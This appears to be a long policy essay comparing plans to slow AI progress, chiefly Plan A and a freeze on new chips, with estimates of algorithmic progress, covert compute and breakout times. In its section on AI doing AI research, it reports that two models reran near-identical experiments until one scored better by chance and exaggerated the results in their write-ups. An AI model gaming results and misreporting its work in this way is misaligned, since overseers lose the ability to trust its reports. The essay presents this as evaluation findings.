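*Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence of this kind could lead to military escalation. Large AI projects, perhaps with government backing, would probably have much better security than today's. If they became very hard to hack or sabotage, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Under Plan A, rivals would try to avoid this by agreeing on the weak points in advance. The data centres would stay within easy reach of the rival, and the chips would stop working without its permission. Neither side would need to bomb the other's territory, though Kokotajlo admits that a world war could still follow.

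One advantage of sabotage over mutually assured compute destruction is that a government could damage a single project, perhaps in secret, and expect a limited response. Under Plan A, it would have few options between diplomatic pressure and the loss of most of both economies. It might be more willing to disable one data centre than to destroy them all, and the cheater would know this. A deal could therefore include smaller penalties, such as letting each side switch off a fixed share of the other's chips for a month. But a month might be too long if a full intelligence explosion took only two weeks.

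Other researchers doubt that deterrence by sabotage would work even in its original form, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several of them. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft agreement, set out changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation wrote about the risk that a race for advanced AI leads to preventive attacks.

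## The case for freezing the number of chips while software improves

Under Plan A, governments would hold software back and let the number of chips grow. Davidson leans towards the reverse. In Forethought's critique of Plan A, he suggests that governments ban new AI chips and new fabs, then let AI improve slowly through better software on existing chips.

### Davidson's argument

If a deal to freeze chip numbers failed after ten years, the race would restart with the chips that existed at the beginning, whereas under Plan A it would restart with about 10,000 times as many. Davidson also expects a freeze to make pauses easier to keep. Fewer companies and countries could run a fast intelligence explosion, so governments would have less reason to fear that a rival was about to start one. They would also have more time to notice an explosion and respond.

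One reader of Forethought's post also worries most about chips, despite doubting that today's language models are close to causing an intelligence explosion. These models need slow retraining to learn a new skill in depth, but revenue from them pays for a huge build-up of chips. If someone invents a better kind of AI, it will have far more hardware to run on than it would have had ten years ago. The reader therefore wants policy to focus on chips and their supply chain.

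Davidson isn't sure whether it is safer overall to add chips or to improve software, and he suspects Plan A's authors aren't sure either. He argues for starting with software because governments could change course more easily. Over time they will learn whether they can destroy a cheater's data centres quickly, whether inspectors can rule out covert projects, and whether developers can write software that a covert project couldn't use. If governments freeze chips and then find they can't trust the more efficient models, they can allow more chips, though building them would take a while. If they add many more chips and then find they can't reliably monitor or destroy data centres, they would have to demolish hugely valuable data centres and fabs, which people would be very reluctant to do.

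This argument leaves out Kokotajlo's point that nobody can really uninvent an algorithm. If governments let software improve first and allowed more chips later, more efficient methods would already exist, so each chip could do more towards superintelligence. Plan A has a milder version of the same problem, because companies would publish methods they weren't allowed to use. Letting software improve first therefore leaves governments the most options if they hold progress to a slow pace or change their minds early.

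A freeze would also preserve the United States' large lead over China in compute, which Plan A would shrink. Davidson wants a plan that better preserves the current balance, because he thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. But a freeze would make a deal harder to reach if Salib is right that China will refuse to stay in second place permanently.

### Why the breakout time still shrinks

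Suppose a country's chips could reach superintelligence in ten years with today's methods, and the country never gets another chip. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain from better algorithms at roughly threefold a year, based on data on language models from 2012 to 2023. After one year at that rate, the same chips could do the work in three years and four months.

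| Years since the freeze | Breakout time if efficiency triples each year | Breakout time if efficiency grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 3.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 4 months | 5.8 years |
| 5 | 2 weeks | 4 years |

The table assumes that the country stops improving its methods once it starts its dash. If it kept improving them, it would finish sooner. To hold the breakout time at ten years, governments would have to remove two-thirds of the remaining chips every year if methods improved at the faster rate, or a sixth if they improved at the slower one.

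Davidson's plan therefore depends heavily on software improving slowly. If software efficiency improved by 20% a year, a ten-year breakout time would stay above one year for more than 12 years. If efficiency tripled every year, it would fall below one year after just over two years. A freeze still removes a large part of the problem, because if the number of chips grew fivefold a year, as it does early in Plan A, the breakout time would fall from ten years to two within the first year even if software didn't improve.

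One participant in the discussion of Plan A thought regulators could slow algorithmic progress by no more than half. If progress continued at half its usual speed, the breakout time in the example would take about four years to fall below one year.

### Plan A*

Governments might slow software progress more by leaving researchers short of chips. A staff member of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who had worked on Plan A for many months, suggested this in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. This variant, "Plan A*", would keep much of Plan A, but governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of building huge numbers of data centres. Algorithmic research could continue, but governments would expect the shortage of chips to slow it substantially. The estimate mentioned earlier, a gain of 15 to 30 years in many cases, was for this plan.

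The comment includes no calculation for its estimate. Under the formula from the section on chips and algorithms, the ten-year task takes 1.6 years with no limits on chips or software. Freezing the chip stock alone can't add 15 years, because the task would take only ten years even if algorithms stopped improving. To add 15 years, governments would also have to remove most of the chips, and algorithmic progress would have to slow a great deal.

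| Chips left | Slowdown in algorithmic progress needed to gain 15 years | Slowdown needed to gain 30 years | Range of earlier estimates for such a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 times | 17 times | 2–6 times |
| 1% | 3 times | 7 times | 3–40 times |

The proponent's figure therefore looks doubtful if governments remove 90% of the chips and plausible if they remove 99%. With a 99% cut, every estimate except the guess by the AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027 gives a gain of at least 15 years. If the task needed more than ten years of work, milder cuts would allow longer delays. But the calculation leaves out any acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, which would shorten the delays.

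Slower growth in compute might also cause a long delay, even if compute is never cut. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute to forecast when AI will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Their model puts this milestone seven years later than extrapolating the past trend would, though it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

One of Plan A's authors replied that Plan A* was one of about five plans that could compete with theirs. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, concedes that limiting AI mainly through compute would address Davidson's worry about dry tinder and would be easier to enforce than Plan A. Its author wants to see such a plan worked out as a full scenario. Nobody had published one as detailed as Plan A's, so the plan may have practical problems that more detail would expose.

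### Leaks to covert projects

Software progress also helps covert projects, which is partly why Plan A adds chips instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that one group's use of an algorithm doesn't make it less available to others.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three sets of rules. Under the most open rules, companies publish nearly all their research. Under stricter rules, the research stays inside secure sites, but researchers can come and go, and auditors release partly redacted reports. Under the strictest rules, researchers and auditors stay on site and can't send any information out. The estimates are very rough, and the people who made them say they aren't security experts.

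| Rules | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Gain for a covert project after five years | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | 67% | 40 times | 90% |
| Filtered reports | 47% | 13 times | 40% |
| Sealed sites | 14% | 2 times | none |

The third column assumes that the efficiency of legal software triples every year and measures progress in doublings, so 67% of the progress means 67% of the doublings. The last column comes from one of Plan A's authors. With public research, a covert project with 1% of the world's chips could do as much after five years as 40% of the world's chips could when the freeze began. With sealed sites, it could do only as much as about 2% of the world's chips could at the start.

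A covert project could also make some discoveries itself. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* asked what would stop such a project from recreating algorithms that the rest of the world had banned. Plan A has this problem too, but it would matter less there because the legal projects would have far more chips.

Davidson suggests three ways to reduce leaks: better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software tied to particular hardware.

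Better security would help keep algorithmic ideas from leaking, but strong security would be burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal or leak these ideas. The experts thought that even weak adversaries could easily exploit human sources and careless staff. An idea as valuable as the transformer is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The top two of their five levels of protection would require measures such as isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

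Secrecy would also make companies harder to oversee. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies that could hide their research from rivals would again have a reason to develop neuralese, and perhaps to persuade the government that it was less dangerous than it sounds.

A small covert project would gain little from stealing methods that work only on very large numbers of chips. More generally, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to a group with enough compute, data and engineers to use it. Plan A also calls for regulators to favour methods that depend on scale. But regulators would have to know which methods do, and researchers often lack the measurements to tell. Regulators might also have to reject a safer method because it worked well on a small number of chips.

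Tying software to particular hardware is difficult to combine with a freeze. The aim is to make the best software run very inefficiently on a covert project's chips. But a covert project would probably use chips diverted from the legal supply, which would be the same models that legal projects use. Fabs could make specialised chips to replace old ones, but governments would then have to let some production continue. Engineers, or capable AIs, might also rewrite the software for the hidden chips.

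None of Davidson's remedies would do much against an open breach. A government could seize the data centres on its territory, which would have the right hardware, enough chips, and software that already ran on them. A freeze would still limit how many chips it could seize.

### Losing readable reasoning

Davidson admits that adding chips is probably safer than improving software as a way to make AI more capable, and he calls this "a big deal". With a fixed number of chips, developers have more reason to save compute by using smaller models that reason in neuralese instead of readable text.

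He replies that developers will have to learn to align such models eventually. Under Plan A, they would first use extra chips to build highly capable models that are easier to align, then have those models develop neuralese. With a freeze, they would attempt this difficult step with help from less capable models, but the smaller chip stock would make it easier to go slowly and to pause if something went wrong. Davidson thinks the better order depends on how stable a slowdown would be with the larger chip stock.

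Developers may also be able to improve software for some time without neuralese. Better training data and practice tasks can make a model more capable while it still reasons in text. Large collections of data and tasks are harder to leak than a short description of a new design, and even the most open version of Plan A would let companies keep much of their data private. Governments could allow this kind of progress first and restrict methods that are easier to leak. But developers need chips to create practice tasks and train models on them, so a freeze would limit how far they could get this way.

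## How fast algorithms would improve without more chips

Davidson's freeze gains much time only if software improves slowly on the remaining chips. Nobody has observed how fast software improves under a freeze, because every estimate of algorithmic progress comes from years when compute was also growing quickly. Without that growth, the rate would depend on how much past progress needed new chips and how far AI researchers could make up for the shortage.

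### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually choose a level of performance and work out how much less compute developers need to reach it each year. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a leading program with the same accuracy fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, according to Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

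Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress by training small language models on combinations of recipe and data, using one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP per run, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

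Whitfill and colleagues, whose forecast appeared in the section on chips and algorithms, instead inferred the rate of algorithmic progress from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They estimated a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. Their central estimate is close to the one in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues.

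| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to make up for losing 90% of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | 1.8 times | 4.0 years |
| Patel and Han, small language models | 1.9 times | 3.6 years |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, language models to 2023 | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues, task length | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 times | 1.0 year |

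The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Patel and Han covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An estimate based on pretraining alone misses such gains, so the higher figures at the bottom of the table are probably a better guide to recent progress than those at the top, although they are also the least certain.

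### Gains that appear only at large scale

How much a better method helps can depend on the scale at which it is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher standard, which takes more compute with either design. At the amounts of compute that labs used in 2017, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated it at 60-fold. Scher and colleagues cite a much lower estimate of 7.2-fold, and some of the disagreement may come from the scale at which researchers made the comparison.

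Other improvements helped about equally at every scale in these experiments. They included the later refinements to the transformer and the choice of optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch).

Some algorithms, such as the transformer, bring larger gains in larger training runs. A country that keeps its chips but cannot add more would keep the gains it already has, and lose only the extra gains that larger runs would have brought. If it loses 99% of its chips, its existing methods may also become less effective, so its effective compute could fall by more than 99%.

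Patel and Han think that much research on model design mainly made larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, or the data can overflow the chips' memory. Fixing these problems let labs use more compute, even if the fixes saved little at small scale. With a fixed number of chips, fewer new problems of this kind would arise, and solving them would help less.

Training data might keep improving without more chips. Researchers can test a new text filter by training small models on its output, which takes few chips, and AI researchers could run many such tests. Data also brought the larger gain in Patel and Han's experiments. But Patel and Han expect filtering to help large models less, because they have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. Labs may also run short of new text, and Patel and Han didn't test whether AI-written text can replace it.

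### A forecast in which research depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues measure AI's ability by its time horizon. An AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially, at almost the same rate.

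The forecast links the two trends with a pair of equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve. E is the compute that a lab spends on experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

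If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, usually within months. When training compute and experiments grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of the second equation because they found it plausible that compute is the main constraint and because it keeps the mathematics simple. In an appendix they add human staff, using estimates for OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they don't model AI researchers, whose numbers could rise much faster than a company can hire people.

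A test of the theory used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. If the theory is right, each tenfold increase in compute should multiply the time horizon by the same amount. This was roughly true over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for models that had too little training data for their size. On this slope, ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

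The test is limited because it covers only two model families, most of the time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, and the gains level off somewhat among the largest models. It is also evidence only about the first equation, while the time gained by limiting chips depends mainly on the second. Comparing finished models from one family can't show whether researchers would have found fewer ideas with less compute.

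The forecast uses OpenAI's projection that compute will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. This slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The delay is longer for harder tasks because more of the progress towards them comes after 2028. If the levelling-off among large models is real, the delays also grow, and AI that can complete week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

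These figures assume compute grows more slowly, but the second equation can also describe a halt in that growth. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so a given amount of experimental compute always adds the same amount of efficiency. If efficiency was tripling every year when compute stopped growing, it would then grow as follows.

| Years after compute stops growing | Efficiency if it keeps tripling | Efficiency if research depends on compute |
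|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 6.5 times |
| 10 | 59,000 times | 12 times |

The ten-year task from the earlier sections would take about 3.5 years after a production halt, instead of 2.3. If 90% of the chips were also gone, it would take about 35 years instead of 4.3, because the loss would slow both the research and the use of its results. The values of λ and β are partly guesswork. Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio of the two at 0.95 for OpenAI, but there is no comparable estimate of either value alone. If extra experiments bring diminishing returns, so that λ is below 1, losing chips slows research less.

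### Rapid progress on a fixed chip stock

Eth and Davidson argue that software could improve very fast on a fixed number of chips. They reason that a lab that develops AI able to do all the work of AI research could soon run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If this set off an intelligence explosion without new chips, it would be what they call a software intelligence explosion.

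New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. To judge which effect is stronger, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. If software efficiency doubles more than once each time research effort doubles, progress speeds up. They find that it probably has, and conclude that the first AI able to do all AI research could produce far more capable AI within months, even with no new chips.

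This comparison is weakened by the fact that human researchers had more compute each year. If some of the past progress came from the extra experiments this allowed, Eth and Davidson attribute too much of it to the researchers.

The estimates in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix can be used to check roughly whether algorithmic progress would accelerate without more chips. In these estimates, labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute has one-third. If compute stays fixed, AI does all the labour, and the other estimates for OpenAI still hold, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to roughly triple the effective research workforce for progress to accelerate. If it only doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, the percentage rate of progress falls over time and there is no explosion. AI researchers would therefore have to become more skilled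 or faster as well as more numerous, which is possible because better methods produce smarter models as well as models that need less compute.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a fixed chip stock limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation of AI can take months. But they argue that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could complete more of them in less time. This works best, however, if small experiments predict the results of large runs. Researchers who could only test the transformer on small models, for example, would have seen a much smaller advantage than it has at scale.

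*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post, gives another reason to expect slower progress. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. The author thinks today's AI can learn a new skill in depth only when a lab trains another model. That takes weeks to months, most of it spent waiting for the chips to run the training, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't shorten it much. Smaller models would train faster, but the author expects them to be too weak to do the research.

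A commenter on the post attributes over 90% of algorithmic progress to the growth of compute. If that is right, and efficiency now triples each year, it would improve by only about 12% a year on a fixed stock of chips. The ten-year task would take nearly seven years, or 3.4 years if the share were 50%. Another commenter finds the argument partly convincing but weaker when compared with the data. The post's author still gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, because someone could at any time invent a method that learns quickly, and existing chips already seem to be enough to exploit it.

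### AI doing AI research in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI can make up for missing chips comes from tests of AI as a researcher. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models try to invent a training method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that describes it.

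GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated the results. With a fixed stock of chips, such reruns would use up scarce compute, and people would have to check every claim.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about the method in training, but neither matched the original paper. Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but also that recent models do far better than models of a year earlier would have.

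*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to learn more from each experiment, which is closer to what a group short of chips would need. A model designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and compute, and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task.

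Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute to reach the same score, an advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this kind of efficiency doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. If the recent trend continued and also applied to the research that matters most, better choice of experiments would take about ten months to make up for the loss of 90% of a lab's experimental compute. It wouldn't reduce the compute needed for the final training run.

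There are several reasons not to expect that. The models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks were small and had a quick, reliable measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also measured only how well a model uses one chip over time, not how well it would use a large cluster.

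The models also didn't invent any new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found only standard recipes and combinations or modifications of known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better. But it fits Owen and Bye's finding that the models struggled to come up with a new method. AI seems to have become very good at getting results quickly from known ideas, which could still bring large gains for a group with access to many unused ones.

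When Jaffe and Sherburn applied their trend to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that better research judgement alone could sustain an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call these results naive extrapolations. The changes show that such forecasts depend heavily on a quantity researchers have only begun to measure.

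### Have the labs sped up?

If AI were already making research much faster, progress inside the labs should have sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

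More chips also lower the loss, so the chart can't show how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms, let alone from algorithms that AI discovered. LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used compute that was already available. If so, part of the jump was a one-time gain, and part depended on having the chips.

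Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so it could improve sharply without a matching jump in what the model can do.

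Capabilities had already sped up once before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when labs started training reasoning models with reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's models had no such acceleration in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, and suggests that it may have had the same cause. If so, each company would have roughly doubled its rate of progress once by adopting reasoning training, without much help from AI doing the research.

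Outsiders can't easily settle this question. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

OpenAI's figures show why AI that speeds up coding might not speed up research as much. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI said that use of its coding agent and its supply of compute had both increased at the same time. Compute could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease. If AI agents can set up ten times as many experiments and the number of chips stays the same, most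 of those experiments will have to wait or shrink.

The evidence from 2026 makes it unlikely that halting chip production would stop algorithmic progress, since AI already uses small experiments very efficiently. The evidence doesn't yet show that AI could keep up the past rate of progress without more compute, because no lab has tried and all the trends above come from companies whose chip supply was growing.

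### Pausing a training run while research continues

Delaying a training run also slows AI progress, but it restricts neither chips nor research. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The project thinks the actual postponement would be slightly longer.

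The estimate is so low because a pretraining run is only one step in developing AI. During the six weeks, researchers can keep testing methods and training existing models further, then use what they find in the delayed run. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, six weeks of research makes that run about 14% more efficient, which recovers some of the lost time.

Delaying the use of new models in research slows progress more, per day of delay, than delaying pretraining. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland's median estimate is that keeping to this throughout takeoff would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens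 once. All these figures come from a single forecasting model, and the comparison between them is more reliable than the number of days.

A longer pause in pretraining would have the same weakness. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs agree not to push pretraining loss below a common limit until they can better understand and monitor AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Labs would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning and could spend the pause looking for better training methods.

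*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the unused methods an overhang. As with the forbidden algorithms under Plan A, a company could adopt them as soon as it broke the limit or the limit ended, and perhaps return to near its original path. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter AI without breaking the limit.

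Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because the overhang does harm only if the later rush outweighs the time gained, and governments or labs might lift the limit gradually. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research into pretraining methods. Limiting the compute that labs use for research would also create an overhang, since a lab could quickly move the chips back to research. For now, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international deal.

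## How many chips could be hidden, and how quickly production could restart

A halt lengthens breakout time only for groups that can neither hide chips nor make new ones. The added delay would depend on how many chips exist, who knows where they are, and how long a country would need to restart production.

### The size and location of the stock

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were probably running, assuming data centres take three months to install new chips. The stock had tripled in a year.

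Growth since then is less certain. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Continuing these trends through 2026 gives between 53 and 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. This section uses 55 million as a round figure, which may be somewhat low. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July the 60 or so largest sites, some of them still under construction, had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million already in July.

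The largest sites therefore hold only about a quarter of the chips. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised Kokotajlo's interview for 80,000 Hours, put about 99% of AI-relevant compute in "large, declarable data centres". Both figures can be right, because a data centre far smaller than the top 60, which average nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents each, can still be too big to overlook. But if the other 32 million H100-equivalents were in sites of 10,000 each, inspectors would have 3,200 more sites to visit.

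Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so these five companies' records would account for most of it. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that Epoch AI's researchers could work this out from customs records because Taiwanese plants package nearly all advanced AI chips. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

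### How many chips inspectors might miss

Because of this concentration, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors could trace the chips outside large data centres through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

A second estimate concerns how much AI compute a government could deliberately hide. The project considered a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal, while the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. According to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the effort would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. One of Plan A's authors gives the median as roughly 0.5% and thinks an American covert project could manage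 about the same, though the team has studied that case less closely.

Alexander applies the 98.5% figure to China's chips alone, and the remaining 1.5% of China's compute is only about 0.15% of the world's. To reach 0.5% of the world's compute from its own stock, China would have to hide about one-twentieth of its compute. The median therefore requires either that inspectors account for considerably less than 98.5% of China's chips or that some of the hidden chips come from abroad.

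Past smuggling gives a rough check on the AI Futures Project's median of 0.5%. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* estimates the value of chips smuggled along one route in 2024 and 2025, and $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100s at about $30,000 each. The world's stock at the end of 2024 was around 7 million H100-equivalents, so 0.5% of it was about 35,000, towards the bottom of the CNAS range. The median thus looks low by the standards of 2024 and depends on much better enforcement. But a covert project would have to hide its chips for years from inspectors in the country, while smugglers in 2024 only had to get past export controls.

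The estimate is provisional. The people who wrote Plan A report that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it, and that they remain quite uncertain.

### Why large sites are hard to hide

In the companion pages to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI argues that large data centres can be detected by their electricity demand, since each chip uses about as much power as an average American home. A large data centre also needs heavy-duty electrical equipment and constantly gives off heat. Satellites can already identify such sites, and MIRI suggests that governments could find most high-end AI chips this way even without anyone's cooperation.

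Epoch AI's figures give a rough estimate of how much power a covert project would need. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a total demand of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, its power figures cover only the chips, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, which would be about 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres, with 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, average 1.1 kilowatts each. Half a percent of today's stock is about 275,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 300 to 400 megawatts, as much as about a quarter of a million American homes. A single site that large would be very hard to miss. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 11 to 14 megawatts, so it would be easier to miss.

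Electricity use also becomes a weaker clue as chips become more efficient. OpenAI's data centres used about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 two years later. If that continued, the power needed for a given amount of compute would halve about every two and a half years. A halt to chip production would stop this decline, so the sites that inspectors can find today would stay as easy to find.

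Ordinary phones and computers are a poor substitute for hidden AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest training run on scattered machines so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

### What half a percent means in breakout time

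A covert project with 275,000 H100-equivalents (80% interval 55,000 to 770,000) would have less compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at 386,000. But at full speed the project could do 10^24 FLOP, the limit above which the MIRI draft bans training runs, in about an hour.

The same share will amount to more chips as the world's stock grows. The AI Futures Project expects the stock to have grown to around 300 million H100-equivalents by the time of the deal, so its median covert project has 1.5 million, over five times as many as 0.5% of today's stock. Halting production early would therefore limit covert projects even if inspectors never got better at finding chips.

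Breakout time depends on how a covert project compares with a leading lab. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, or 20 to 30 times as much as a project with 0.5% would have. One of Plan A's authors also says that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. Suppose that the lab's breakout time was one year, and that the covert project starts with the same models and methods but a thirtieth of the compute. The rules from the section on chips and algorithms then give these breakout times:

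| How progress depends on chips | 1.4% of world compute | 0.5% | 0.1% |
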